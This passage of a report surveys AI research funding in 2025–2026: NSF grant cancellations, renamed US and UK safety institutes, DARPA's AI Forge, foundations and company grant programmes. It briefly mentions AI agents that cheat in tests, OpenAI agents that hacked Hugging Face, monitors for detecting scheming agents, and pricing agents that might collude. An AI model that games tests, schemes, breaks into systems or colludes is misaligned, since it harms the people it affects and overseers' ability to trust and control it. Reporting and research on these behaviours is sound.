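In April 2025 NSF began cancelling grants it had already awarded. In a statement quoted by the earth-science magazine Eos, it said the cancelled awards did not fit its priorities, "including but not limited to" awards on diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) and on misinformation. The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting office, put the first round at 402 grants worth $233 million.

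Sources disagree on the size of even the first round. Nextgov/FCW's *NSF cancels over 400 grants covering disinformation, deepfakes and STEM education* (2025) used a leaked spreadsheet to count about 430 grants worth $328 million, which is $95 million more than another estimate for what must be nearly the same list. Within weeks the total had passed 1,400 grants and $1 billion. NSF then published its own list, which ran to 21 May. COSSA's *NSF Releases List of Terminated Grants* counts 1,752 grants on it, worth $1.4 billion.

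Most of the cancelled grant money had been for education. NSF's directorate for science education lost 839 grants worth $888 million, many times the Fairness in AI programme's total budget. The directorate for social, behavioural and economic sciences lost 320 smaller grants, averaging about $284,000 and totalling $91 million.

FedScoop's *Records show White House, DOGE involvement in National Science Foundation grant terminations* (2026) reports, from federal records, that DOGE initiated terminations across the agency and that the White House also flagged awards to cut. The cuts also seem to reflect an October 2024 list in which Senator Ted Cruz's committee named 3,483 NSF grants as promoting DEI or what it called neo-Marxist propaganda. The New York Times (2025) reported that many of the cancelled grants were on the list, according to Noam Ross, who helps track the cancellations. Democrats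 on the House science committee had complained that the list's compilers misread scientific terms, for example by taking "biodiversity" to be about DEI.

Some of the cancellations look like the result of keyword searches. The newsletter Indicator found a cancelled grant that had "misinformation" in its abstract but paid for teaching materials about AI. Science News' *See the alarming extent of NIH and NSF funding cuts in 2025* describes a federal grant for research on immune cells in the retina that lost its remaining $490,000. The reason is unclear, but the grant mentions the cells' "diversity".

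Supporters of the cuts think the government should never have paid for this kind of work. In *Gravy Train Ends*, published in the conservative Daily Signal, Stepman (2026) calls the DEI policies behind the grants noxious and in many cases illegal, and welcomes the fall in NSF's spending on them. An elected government can change what it funds next, but ending a three-year project in its second year is harder to defend as a way to save money, because the public has already paid for most of the work and may get none of the results.

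### How many of the grants concerned AI

Grant Witness, a volunteer project that Ross helps run, has the most complete data. It combines reports from researchers with government databases and lists each grant by its serial number. Its volunteers do not fully trust the official figures. They found that NSF's first list included more than 90 grants that had already ended, so cancelling them saved no money.

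These data don't yield a reliable count of grants on AI bias. Grant Witness describes a way of grouping cancelled health grants by topic, but none for cancelled NSF grants. Searching the abstracts for "bias", one of the words the administration has reportedly flagged, would pick up unrelated grants. Fairness researchers can hardly describe their work without the word, but statisticians also use it for estimates that are systematically off. Anyone who chose grants to cancel with such a search would have caught a lot of ordinary statistics along with fairness research, and a count of the losses based on the same search would wrongly include those statistics grants.

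Sorting the cancelled grants by NSF's internal divisions does not help much either. George Washington University's *An Analysis of Funding Patterns, Directorates, and Geographic Distribution* sorts the Grant Witness data this way and warns that its results cannot explain why NSF ended any particular grant. NSF's list of cancelled grants has 593 outside education and the social sciences, worth roughly $400 million. These would include AI fairness projects in computer science, but also everything NSF cancelled in biology, engineering and physics.

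The figures for misinformation are a bit better. Myers (2025) reported in *Trump Administration Cancels Scores of Grants to Study Online Misinformation* that scores of grants had been cancelled by mid-May. In the first round of cancellations, Nextgov/FCW counted nearly two dozen grants across disinformation, election security and several kinds of cybersecurity.

Indicator wrote to the researchers to estimate how much unspent grant money was at risk. About a fifth replied. Most of them had lost their grants, and their total came to about $7.5 million. Scaling up for those who did not reply gives about $30 million, but the true figure may be lower because people who have just lost a grant have more reason to reply. The $30 million is about 2 per cent of the $1.4 billion on NSF's list, though this comparison is rough because the $1.4 billion seems to include money that researchers had already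 spent.

Only part of the misinformation research was about AI. One cancelled grant, at the Rochester Institute of Technology, was for a tool to detect AI-fabricated videos and photographs, which clearly belongs to research on present harms. Another project studied ways to get around censorship in China.

Lisa Fazio, an associate professor at Vanderbilt University in Tennessee, had a grant that was only loosely connected to AI. It funded research on how repeating a lie makes people more likely to believe it, which psychologists were studying long before chatbots. The research matters for AI mainly because a language model can repeat a lie thousands of times, in different words, at almost no cost.

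Maddy Jalbert had a postdoctoral fellowship from NSF to test ways of countering misinformation online. NSF ended it by email eight months into her two-year appointment. The fellowship was her salary, whereas an associate professor who loses a grant usually still has a salary from the university. The cuts therefore hit hardest the young researchers who depend on grants and fellowships for their income, who are also the most able to switch to a subject less likely to lose funding.

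### The courts, and the grants NSF no longer makes

Some researchers got their money back after Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, ordered NSF and two other agencies in June 2025 to restore grants to University of California researchers while their lawsuit continued. She found that ending grants by form letter was probably arbitrary and that cutting research for its association with DEI probably violated the right to free speech. In August a judge in New York refused a similar request from sixteen states. Later that month the Supreme Court, in a case about health research, held that claims for the money in cancelled grants probably belong in a special court for contract disputes with the government. That court can award money but generally can't order an agency to restart a project.

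Physics Today (2025) called the result an "evolving patchwork". Settlements between universities and the administration also restored some grants. Whether a scientist got a grant back could depend more on their employer than on what they studied. Lin's order covered a misinformation researcher at Berkeley but not Fazio at Vanderbilt.

NSF grants that were still cancelled in June 2026 had $762 million in unspent money, according to Scott's *NSF grant data update* (2026). Scott counts only what researchers had not yet spent when NSF stopped their grants, so subtracting this figure from the original $1.4 billion would not show how much the courts had restored.

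Cancellations have also resumed on a small scale. In May 2026, *New Grant Disruptions at NSF* (Ross, 2026) reported the first outright termination since 2025. A month earlier, NSF had suspended 18 grants at Berkeley, saying the researchers had not properly disclosed foreign funding.

For someone who wants to study AI's social effects today, the drop in new NSF grants may matter more than the agency's cancellation of old ones. NSF made about 11,380 awards a year from 2021 to 2024 and about 8,650 in 2025, the fewest since 1985, according to AAU, the association of leading American research universities. In August, *美国NSF发放新拨款数量40年来最少* (文, 2026) reported, citing an article in *Nature*, that the 2026 total was heading for about 6,100. One reason is that NSF now often pays a whole grant upfront, so the same budget covers fewer grants. Another is that the agency set aside $1 billion of its $8.8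 billion budget, largely for "grand challenges" in fields such as advanced materials and AI.

The social science directorate had made only 84 new grants by then, about 11 per cent of its usual number. Most went to AI, cognitive neuroscience and the study of decisions. Sociology, political science, economics and geography got none. An economist who wanted to measure how hiring software affects older applicants would have a better chance of funding if they called the project AI research, but they would still be competing for few awards. The White House has proposed closing the directorate.

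AI as such is not short of federal money. NSF invests more than $700 million a year in it, according to NSF's *Super Intelligence*, and still lists the economic and social effects of AI among the things it wants to understand. (The page has that title because an executive order of 29 September 2026 told agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence".)

### The institutes' new names

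The British and American safety institutes both defined safety broadly at first. When Britain launched its institute in 2023, the government promised to examine everything from bias and misinformation to the remote possibility of humanity losing control of AI. In February 2025 ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute and said it "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". It would concentrate on serious dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and images of child abuse.

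The British list still included loss of control. Long-term safety researchers lost little from the renaming and soon had more money than before, because the Alignment Project opened five months later. Bias researchers lost the chance of support from the government's best-funded AI testing body, although Responsible AI UK and BRAID continued.

The American institute is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. In June 2025 it changed its name from the US AI Safety Institute to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), with the job of being industry's main government contact for testing AI (NIST, 2025). In 2026, after the order on "super intelligence", it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

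MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, described the first change as the same core mission under a new name. That was accurate for testing related to weapons and cyberattacks, but it left out the changes on fairness. *Wired* had reported in March 2025 that NIST removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of the institute's outside partners, and asked them to reduce "ideological bias" instead. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House then told NIST to remove DEI and misinformation from its guidelines on managing AI risks. NIST later also dropped "Safety Institute" from the name of the partners' consortium, and ANSI's *NIST Expands and Renames Its AI Consortium, Invites New Members* (2026) describes the consortium's new focus as measurement, innovation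 and adoption.

CAISSI's current tasks, listed in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, include working on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, assessing rival countries' AI, and resisting foreign regulation that would burden American companies. The list does not mention fairness or bias. It also does not mention loss of control, except perhaps in its reference to covert behaviour in foreign systems. The centre has nevertheless published research on AI agents that cheat in tests, a familiar subject in long-term safety research.

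ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, puts the centre's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The government hired a director in April and fired him within days, and his successor resigned after a few months. The head of NIST has been filling in since. The centre has stopped publishing its assessments, and Congress began asking why in August.

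Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political appointees will soften findings the AI industry dislikes. Others think being closer to the president might bring the centre more money. Funding through Congress would be more secure. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the House science committee approved a bill in June to write the centre into law and authorise its funding.

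### AI Forge

The AI Action Plan also directed DARPA to start a research programme with CAISI and NSF on interpretability, control and adversarial robustness, which long-term safety researchers had reason to welcome. The agencies announced the resulting programme, AI Forge, in June 2026.

DARPA's *AI Forge* sets five challenges in each of three research areas: interpretability, robustness and control. Interpretability and robustness mean much the same here as elsewhere in the field. "Control" covers ways of making AI systems reliably do what people intend. NSF says this work should also lay the groundwork for human control over "future, more capable AI systems", which is close to how Russell or Karnofsky might have put it ten years earlier.

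None of the fifteen challenges is about fairness or bias, because of how the agencies wrote them. They worked from the three areas in the Action Plan and held a workshop in January 2026 with eight leading AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than fifteen defence and intelligence agencies. DARPA justifies the programme by saying that companies neglect these challenges because the work has no quick commercial payoff. This argument is more convincing for military uses than for the subjects in general, since Anthropic and other companies have their own interpretability teams. It would also support research on bias, which companies have even less commercial reason to look for in their own products.

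The money reaches universities through a forum that a non-profit company, Riverside Research, administers. GovSignals' *About AI Forge*, on the site where universities apply, sets out the steps:

1. Riverside Research publishes a call to the forum's members.
2. A university sends in one five-page proposal on one challenge.
3. The AI Forge Governing Council picks some of the teams to present their ideas at a "Pitch Day".
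4. The council chooses the winners, and Riverside Research negotiates a contract with each.
5. The winners have twelve months to do the work and then demonstrate it to the council.

GovSignals lists thirteen government sponsors, all of them defence or intelligence bodies except NSF and CAISI. AI companies will also take part in the forum. DARPA's *AI Forge Program* (2026), the first notice inviting universities to express interest, warned them that company representatives might read their responses. Amazon, by contrast, could not see the proposals submitted to Fairness in AI.

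That notice described projects of $750,000 to $3 million or more, lasting up to a year. The first round capped projects at $1.5 million, including overheads but not computing, which the programme provides separately. This is a lot of money for a university laboratory in a short time, but it lasts for only a fraction of a doctorate. The largest Fairness in AI grants, by comparison, averaged about $417,000 a year over three years.

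Only American citizens and permanent residents may lead a project, though foreign researchers can take part with approval. American computer science departments rely heavily on students and postdocs from abroad, so this rule stops many of the people who do the work from leading it. The programme asks winners to release their results under open-source licences, so a method a laboratory develops for the military could also help someone audit a welfare system.

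Universities have shown strong interest in the forum. DARPA received nearly 130 responses to its notice, and the forum now has 129 member institutions, from Harvard and MIT to Sam Houston State. DARPA expects to make "several" awards a year, so most members will not receive one in any given round. The forum's website lists no active projects yet.

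## Foundations and technology fortunes since 2023

Private donors now give long-term safety research many times what they gave in 2022, and Coefficient Giving is still by far the largest donor. Foundations concerned with present harms have also promised more money, much of it for advocacy, journalism and community projects. Both fields may soon have access to far larger fortunes held in shares of two companies whose products many of the researchers study.

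### Coefficient Giving's expansion

According to Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, the foundation committed $168 million to technical safety research, AI security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. It expects to pass $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

Some of this money will take years to arrive. The foundation's grantmakers recently recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI's progress.

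Coefficient Giving wants to make grants quickly, partly because its staff think transformative AI may arrive within a few years. They also expect a wave of new donors and want organisations to be ready to use the money. Hiring and planning take time, so they consider a grant today worth more than the same grant in two years. But the new donors have not yet given anything, and if they prefer other causes, Coefficient Giving will have encouraged its grantees to grow to a size that only it can fund.

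To spend faster, the foundation shortened its investigations and cut the number of people who must actively approve a grant, typically to one besides the investigator. One early result was an initial $10 million for Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician, to set up an institute that encourages top mathematicians to work on AI safety. Coefficient Giving approved it 12 days after the first conversation.

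A Fields Medal is good evidence that someone can attract other mathematicians, but not that he can run an institute, and 12 days is little time to find out. This is only an initial grant, so the foundation can at least decline to give more if the institute disappoints.

The grants have also become much larger. Most of the foundation's grants above $20 million for reducing global catastrophic risks date from 2026. The largest, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. This is nearly three times what Open Philanthropy committed to found CSET in 2019. A grant this large avoids the usual trouble with soft money, but if Irving's approach turns out to be wrong, a lot of money will have been spent on it.

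Coefficient Giving now looks for people to start new safety organisations instead of waiting for them to bring it ideas. In September it launched a search called Project Tailwind, and it especially wants to hear from staff at the leading AI companies. Funding ranges from $200,000 for an early idea to more than $200 million for an organisation ready to expand, according to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest from the grantmaking platform Manifund.

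A professor who needs to pay one doctoral student has little use for such a programme. The foundation's 2025 call for research proposals suited professors better, but the calls Manifund listed as open in November 2026 were for training, events and other field-building.

Outsiders cannot easily track the grants either. Manifund searched the foundation's public database for the grants to Resolution and Tsimerman and the new one to Redwood, and found none of them. It estimates that Coefficient Giving will give more to AI safety in 2026 than the other twelve funders in its digest combined. So the field still has one main donor, as it did in 2022, and two of that donor's employees can now approve most grants.

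### How the Survival and Flourishing Fund chooses

Most committees have to agree on a list, so a project that divides the members tends to lose. Jaan Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund gets round this by letting each evaluator direct part of the money. The steps are as follows, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*:

1. Each evaluator estimates how much good an extra dollar would do at each applicant. The estimate usually falls as the applicant gets more, because the first dollars pay for the most important work.
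2. The evaluators discuss their estimates and revise them.
3. Tallinn makes similar estimates about the evaluators, stating how useful he thinks it would be to let each of them direct another dollar.
4. Software simulates ways of dividing the money on the basis of all these estimates, and Tallinn makes the final adjustments.

The fund also creates an artificial evaluator, whose estimates are the average of the other evaluators' estimates, and gives it money to direct. Suppose two evaluators estimate how much good the first $100,000 would do at each of three laboratories. Each of them has $100,000 to direct, as does the artificial evaluator.

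| Laboratory | Evaluator 1 | Evaluator 2 | Artificial evaluator (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| B | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| C | 7 | 7 | 7 |

Evaluator 1 funds laboratory A, evaluator 2 funds laboratory B, and the artificial evaluator funds laboratory C, which was nobody's first choice. A and B each get funding even though one evaluator thought it worthless.

The Centre for the Governance of AI had a similar result in 2025. The fund had divided its twelve evaluators into Main, Freedom and Fairness tracks. The Main Track recommended nothing for the centre, the Freedom Track $7,000 and the Fairness Track $318,000. The artificial evaluator added $431,000, for a total of $756,000. The centre had already received $60,000 of that as a quick advance, and Tallinn offered the remaining $696,000 only as a match for gifts from other donors.

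The Fairness Track brought in people from outside the fund's usual circle. Its three evaluators included Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, who study the divide between the two fields. The evaluators gave $170,000 to Angelina Wang's Responsible AI Lab at Cornell University, which got nothing from the other tracks. But the track directed only $1.8 million of the $34.3 million the fund recommended that year, less than the fund had planned for it. The Freedom Track directed $14 million, more than three times the top of its planned range.

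A system that lets one enthusiast fund a project will sometimes fund projects that others consider harmful. In 2026 the fund invited nine outside organisations to give non-binding opinions on 30 to 35 disputed grants. According to Manifund, the head of the company that runs the process later admitted that the round had caused confusion, delays and "backlash from some Evaluators", and that some applicants evaluators recommended did not get their grants. The fund also announced a grant to one researcher, then withdrew it because of his public statements.

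Applicants in that round shared $63.1 million, nearly twice as much as in 2025. Dustin Moskovitz, Coefficient Giving's main donor, supplied $29 million of it. Tallinn's fund had been one of the few places researchers could apply after a rejection from Coefficient Giving, and it still is, since its evaluators make their own judgements. But a researcher who wins grants from both may now be getting much of the money from Moskovitz.

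Moskovitz and Tallinn are also among the funders of Lightcone Commons, a newer platform that uses related software and expects to distribute about $45 million in its first round. Each donor would rather let the others pay for a good project and keep their own money for something else. To address this, the platform splits a project's cost among the donors who want it, in proportion to how much each is giving in that round. For example, two donors giving $3 million and $1 million would pay $75,000 and $25,000 towards a $100,000 project.

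### Schmidt Sciences

Schmidt Sciences concentrates more on academics than any other safety funder does. Its money comes from Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive, and his wife, Wendy. In February 2025 it announced $10 million for 27 safety projects, an average of about $370,000 each. Manifund expects it to give about $20 million in 2026, an eighth of the Resolution grant. Safety is a small part of the foundation's AI work, which is mostly about beneficial uses and faster progress.

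In 2026 Schmidt Sciences ran three funding calls on safety, covering the science of trustworthy AI, interpretability, and the safety of many interacting AI systems. It ran the third with the Cooperative AI Foundation, Google DeepMind and others. The first two closed in May, with decisions due in the summer, but Schmidt Sciences had announced no winners by 1 November. The head of its safety programme left in July for the OpenAI Foundation.

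With such a delay, a professor who applied in May could not use the money to offer a place to a doctoral student starting that autumn.

### The OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit, owns 26 per cent of OpenAI and appoints its board. In *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, Olson (2026) values the stake at about $130 billion, which would make the foundation far richer than any other funder of either field.

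In June 2026 the foundation said it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for "AI resilience", a programme covering the safety of AI models, biological and cyber threats, and AI's effects on young people. By 1 November, according to Manifund, the foundation had not published a list of these grants, and safety researchers had no way to apply. It had publicly named three people working on the programme.

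The foundation also plans to invest more than $1 billion across all its programmes within a year. Manifund cites a September report in Inside Philanthropy that the foundation had approved over $750 million in grant agreements and paid out nearly $200 million. Grant agreements count towards the $1 billion goal, so the foundation could meet it with much of the money still unpaid.

The OpenAI Foundation has been more open about its grants to communities. Its *Supporting Communities* (2026) lists 163 American non-profits that will share $50 million to explore how AI could help with social services, the arts and local journalism. They may spend the money as they see fit and need not use OpenAI's products. An earlier fund of the same size gave $40.5 million to 208 organisations in its first wave, according to the foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund*. In October the foundation announced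 a $50 million partnership with the Rockefeller Foundation to help cities improve public services with AI.

These grants mainly fund the use of AI, which may do a lot of good. But a food bank that tries out a chatbot may learn whether the chatbot is useful without finding out whether it treats some clients worse than others.

### Humanity AI

In October 2025, ten American foundations launched Humanity AI and pledged $500 million over five years, the largest new commitment to work on AI's present harms. Three of the members, Ford, MacArthur and Mozilla, had each supported Gebru's institute or Buolamwini's. Others, such as the Mellon Foundation, are better known for funding the arts and humanities.

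The $500 million covers both grants that members can make through their own programmes and their contributions to a pooled fund that Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors manages. According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations Commit $500 Million to Curb AI Developers’ Influence* (2025), each member must make grants in at least one of five areas: democracy, education, humanities and culture, labour and the economy, and security.

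The areas are broad. "Security", as the MacArthur Foundation describes it, includes automated decisions about credit, a classic subject of bias research. "Humanities and culture" includes protecting artists' work from theft. A foundation could therefore keep its pledge without funding any studies of bias. The coalition describes the grants as new investments, but outsiders can't easily tell which ones a member would have made anyway.

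The coalition announced the first grants from the pooled fund, totalling $8 million, on 12 May 2026. The Data & Society project on giving communities a voice in AI received $3 million. Ten other organisations received $500,000 each, according to the Ford Foundation. AI Now will use its grant for policy research on AI's effects on labour, climate and government, and DAIR will connect researchers who work with communities. Other grants went to the Partnership on AI, the Pulitzer Center (to train journalists) and Student Defense (to provide guidance to colleges).

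In September Humanity AI opened a $10 million call to American non-profits, with grants of $75,000 to $1 million for up to three years. Humanity AI's *Open Call for Proposals* (2026) requires that the people affected by AI set the goals and lead the work. For example, teachers could write rules for AI in schools, or workers could challenge surveillance by their employer. The call closed on 21 October, as scheduled (Humanity AI, 2026), and the coalition has not yet named any recipients.

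The call excludes projects that are primarily research and do not advance "community leadership and action". Audits are eligible only in education, labour or culture. "Gender Shades" would have had trouble qualifying, because Buolamwini and Gebru chose the question themselves and face recognition fits more naturally under security or democracy, which this call leaves out.

Members defend the emphasis on action. Siegel Endowment's *Who Controls AI?* describes the first grants as investments in "Building Power, Not Just Commentary". The record of the Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative partly supports them, since the ACLU's policy lawyer achieved more than several grantees that produced only papers and prototypes.

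Campaigns need evidence, and the American government is already paying for less of it. If foundations also prefer action to research, campaigners may in a few years have to rely on studies of products that no longer exist.

European donors have similar priorities. The European AI & Society Fund's *Call for proposals* offers €2 million, in grants of up to €150,000, for organisations to develop new ways of talking about data centres, jobs and young people's lives.

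### A university grant from Mellon

Universities can still get foundation money for work on present harms. In September 2026 the Mellon Foundation gave Emory University $1.8 million for a network that studies AI with Georgia Tech, Clark Atlanta University and the DataedX Group (Emory News, *Mellon Foundation awards Emory $1.8 million to expand ethical AI research*, 2026). It had given $1.3 million in 2023.

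The network used the first grant to run courses and public events and to give more than $150,000 to community projects. One project, with the Housing Justice League, compiled data on unlawful evictions, which led to work with the Atlanta mayor's housing laboratory. Another studied gaps in training for workers who had lost their jobs to automation. The second grant pays for more public events, a full-time project manager and a media strategy, and supports systems that help food distributors share resources.

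This is a broader idea of research than computer science departments usually have. Lauren Klein, who leads the project, is a professor of both English and data science. She will have data science students train a language model to teach them about the human decisions behind it. The work would fit the humanities category of Humanity AI, of which Mellon is a member.

### How the two kinds of funder differ

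The table compares how four of these funders make grants.

| Funder | Who applies | Who decides | Speed in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Would-be founders; staff also seek out grantees | Usually two staff members | 12 days for Tsimerman's institute |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Organisations and researchers, in a yearly main round | Twelve part-time evaluators, then the donors | About five months |
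| Schmidt Sciences | Mainly academics, through calls | The foundation | No winners named five months after two calls closed |
| Humanity AI's pooled fund | US non-profits, through the open call | The coalition | Seven months from launch to first grants |

The speeds are not strictly comparable. Coefficient Giving showcases Tsimerman's 12 days as an example of its speed, and Humanity AI had to hire staff before it could make grants. But open calls for long-term safety work can also be quick. The Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* offers about $10 million for work on how countries other than the United States and China can make AI safer. The foundation promises an initial application that takes less than an hour and a final decision within eight weeks.

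The two sides' different speeds partly reflect their beliefs. Someone who expects transformative AI within a few years will accept some bad grants to avoid delay. Humanity AI objects to a small group making decisions about AI for everyone else, so it would be odd for two of its employees to decide in two weeks what a community needs. Consulting people takes time, and the harms Humanity AI worries about are likely to persist.

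Donors focused on long-term AI safety also fund advocacy. Tallinn's priorities include liability laws, speed limits on AI development and off-switches, and his fund recommended $1.6 million for the AI Policy Institute in its 2025 round. But technical safety researchers can also find donors who want to fund their work, while researchers who measure bias in hiring software and don't want to organise workers have fewer potential funders.

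### Money from Anthropic and OpenAI

These sums may soon look small. Anthropic and OpenAI were both planning to list on the stock market in late 2026. Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, cites an estimate by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe that the listings would create $370 billion in charitable assets. If the owners gave away a tenth of that each year, they would give nearly $40 billion annually, four to five times what the Gates Foundation spends. About 3 per cent of that annual sum would match everything Coefficient Giving expects to commit to AI safety in 2026.

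Nobody knows how much of the money either field will get. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, told Smith that he had "basically no idea" what his foundation would receive, because Anthropic's donors will each decide for themselves.

Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their shares, Olson reports, and the company gave $3 for every $1 that early employees donated. About half of its staff take part in donation matching.

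Anthropic has also committed 5 per cent of its shares to a new fund, subject to stockholder approval (*Investing in the public benefit*, 2026). The board may add 2 percentage points each time the company's value rises by half above a set baseline. If the baseline were $2 trillion, for example, the fund would start with shares worth $100 billion. If the company's value then reached $3 trillion, the fund could own 7 per cent, worth $210 billion.

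Long-term safety research may receive little of this. Anthropic says it will keep doing that research inside the company. The only use it discusses for the fund is helping workers harmed by AI, a cause closer to Humanity AI's interests than to Coefficient Giving's.

The worry is that people who study AI companies will come to depend on those companies' shareholders. A donor who still owns shares loses money if research leads to strict regulation, and a grantee who hopes for another gift knows this. Rival companies also have reason to be suspicious. After AI agents from OpenAI hacked the software platform Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI brought in Redwood Research to help analyse the incident. Redwood gets much of its money from Coefficient Giving. If Anthropic's staff became Coefficient Giving's main donors, employees of OpenAI's biggest competitor would in effect be paying the investigators,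 and Redwood might find it hard to convince people even if its analysis were fair.

When asked about the impression that Coefficient Giving was the "Anthropic Foundation", Berger said it was "definitely not", and that he did not think it had the same personal stakes in the companies' quarrels as others did. In October 2026 Coefficient Giving also announced that, by default, it and Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, Good Ventures, would keep no shares in the AI and biosecurity companies they invest in. According to Manifund, they donate the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation so that Coefficient Giving has no financial interest in companies that its policy work might affect.

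This rule is sensible, though expensive if the companies do well. But it covers only the foundation's own investments, so a donor who holds a billion dollars in Anthropic shares could still become one of the foundation's largest supporters.

Anthropic has promised that its new fund will not use its shares for lobbying or political giving. The promise still seems to allow grants to a research institute that writes about AI regulation. The OpenAI Foundation has the most direct conflict of interest, since its endowment is a quarter stake in OpenAI. When it pays someone to test whether the company's models are safe, a bad result could reduce the value of the foundation's assets.

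Some critics object to the donors' values more than to their shareholdings. Olson reports that Taylor Budowich, a former White House official, attacked what he called the "insane beliefs" of people at Anthropic about charity. Budowich quoted a 2010 blog post in which Dario Amodei, now the company's chief executive, wrote that an adult's death was perhaps two or three times worse than an infant's. Researchers who take this money may be drawn into such disputes.

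The Astralis Foundation, which has the strictest policy on donors, takes no money from major AI companies or their employees. It pools gifts from more than a dozen donors so that none dominates. According to Manifund, it still planned to raise about $100 million in 2026. That is more than Open Philanthropy gave to the whole field in 2022.

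## Company-sponsored research since 2023

AI companies also pay outside researchers directly. Since 2023 they have joined foundations and other donors in funding three programmes on the safety of advanced AI, each worth about $10 million, and the chipmaker NVIDIA has promised British researchers computing worth $250 million. The companies' calls for proposals on present harms have been smaller. OpenAI's two, on mental health and on teenagers, offer up to $7 million in total.

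Sponsors decide which questions to fund, and they hold much of the data researchers would need to answer them. The published calls for proposals do not give sponsors a veto over results.

### The AI Safety Fund

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, in 2023. That October they set up the AI Safety Fund with Jaan Tallinn and three American foundations, Schmidt Sciences, Packard and Patrick J. McGovern. Together the donors gave a little over $10 million. According to the Forum's *AI Safety Fund*, the money is for independent research on making the most advanced models less dangerous and on standard tests that outsiders can run on them.

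The AI Safety Fund began its first round of grants in April 2024. Late that year it asked for proposals on biosecurity, cybersecurity, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) and synthetic content. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* (December 2025) reported that more than 100 teams applied and 11 received a total of over $5 million. Among the grantees, Apollo Research is building monitors that detect scheming by an agent without looking inside the model, and Morgan State University is comparing how well people do cybersecurity work with and without AI tools.

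Only four of the 11 winners are universities. Judging by the project titles, no grant went to work on synthetic content, the topic closest to present harms.

About a year passed between the fund's call and its announcement, and its management changed during that time. The Meridian Institute, an outside non-profit, ran the fund until June 2025, when the institute announced that it was closing. The Frontier Model Forum, which the donor companies founded, then took over and now manages grants for independent research on those companies' models.

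The fund named no new grantees in the first ten months of 2026, and Manifund thinks the fund is winding down. The Forum says it will spend what is left on narrow projects that remove "urgent bottlenecks". The fund was small for a joint effort by four of the leading AI companies. Coefficient Giving committed about 35 times as much to technical safety research, AI security and field-building in 2025 alone.

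### OpenAI's Superalignment grants

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team to work out how people could control AI systems much more capable than themselves. Ilya Sutskever, one of the company's founders, led it with Jan Leike. OpenAI promised the team a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then.

In December 2023, OpenAI and Eric Schmidt offered $10 million to outside researchers. The Superalignment Fast Grants ranged from $100,000 to $2 million for university laboratories, non-profits and individuals. Graduate students could apply for a one-year fellowship worth $150,000, half as a stipend and half for computing and research costs. Applicants needed no experience in alignment, and OpenAI promised a decision within four weeks of the deadline.

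The team lasted ten months. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the remaining team of about 25 people. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI had never given the team the computing power it promised. OpenAI said it would integrate the team's work more deeply into its other research teams, according to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024).

A student who won a fellowship that spring would therefore have spent most of the year without the team behind the programme. The money may still have arrived on time. But a company's grant programme depends on someone inside the company wanting it to continue, and a reorganisation can suddenly remove that person.

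OpenAI later gave $7.5 million to the British government's Alignment Project. The AI Security Institute picks the projects and would continue to supervise them whatever happened to OpenAI's own teams. OpenAI said its contribution would not influence which projects were chosen, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI and Microsoft Back UK Alignment Project*.

### The multi-agent call

Developers mostly test one AI model at a time. If two shops in the same market set prices with AI agents from different developers, the agents might learn to keep prices high without being told to, even if each behaved well in its developer's tests. Neither developer could discover this alone, because neither has the other's agent.

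In *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026), Google DeepMind offered up to $10 million for such research, with Schmidt Sciences, the Cooperative AI Foundation, Britain's ARIA and Google's charitable arm. The funders want realistic test environments, such as simulated markets, and a better understanding of how groups of agents develop abilities that no single agent has. They also want researchers to attack the systems agents use to prove their identity, and to find ways of monitoring large numbers of agents after release. The budget would cover ten projects at the maximum of $1 million each, or 33 at $300,000.

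The sponsors strongly influenced the agenda, which they drew from three documents, one each by Google DeepMind, ARIA and the Cooperative AI Foundation. They also ask whether commercial interests are unlikely to solve the problem anyway, which is a sensible test for charitable money and should keep the grants from subsidizing Google's product development. Research that advocates a specific policy or law is out of scope, so a team could show that pricing agents collude but could not focus its project on arguing for a ban on them.

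Schmidt Sciences, which runs the call, normally funds long projects through one-year gifts and decides each year whether to continue. A university that needs several years' funding in hand before hiring a postdoctoral researcher can ask for it in advance. Applications closed in August, and by 1 November the sponsors had not named any winners, according to Manifund.

### NVIDIA's computing

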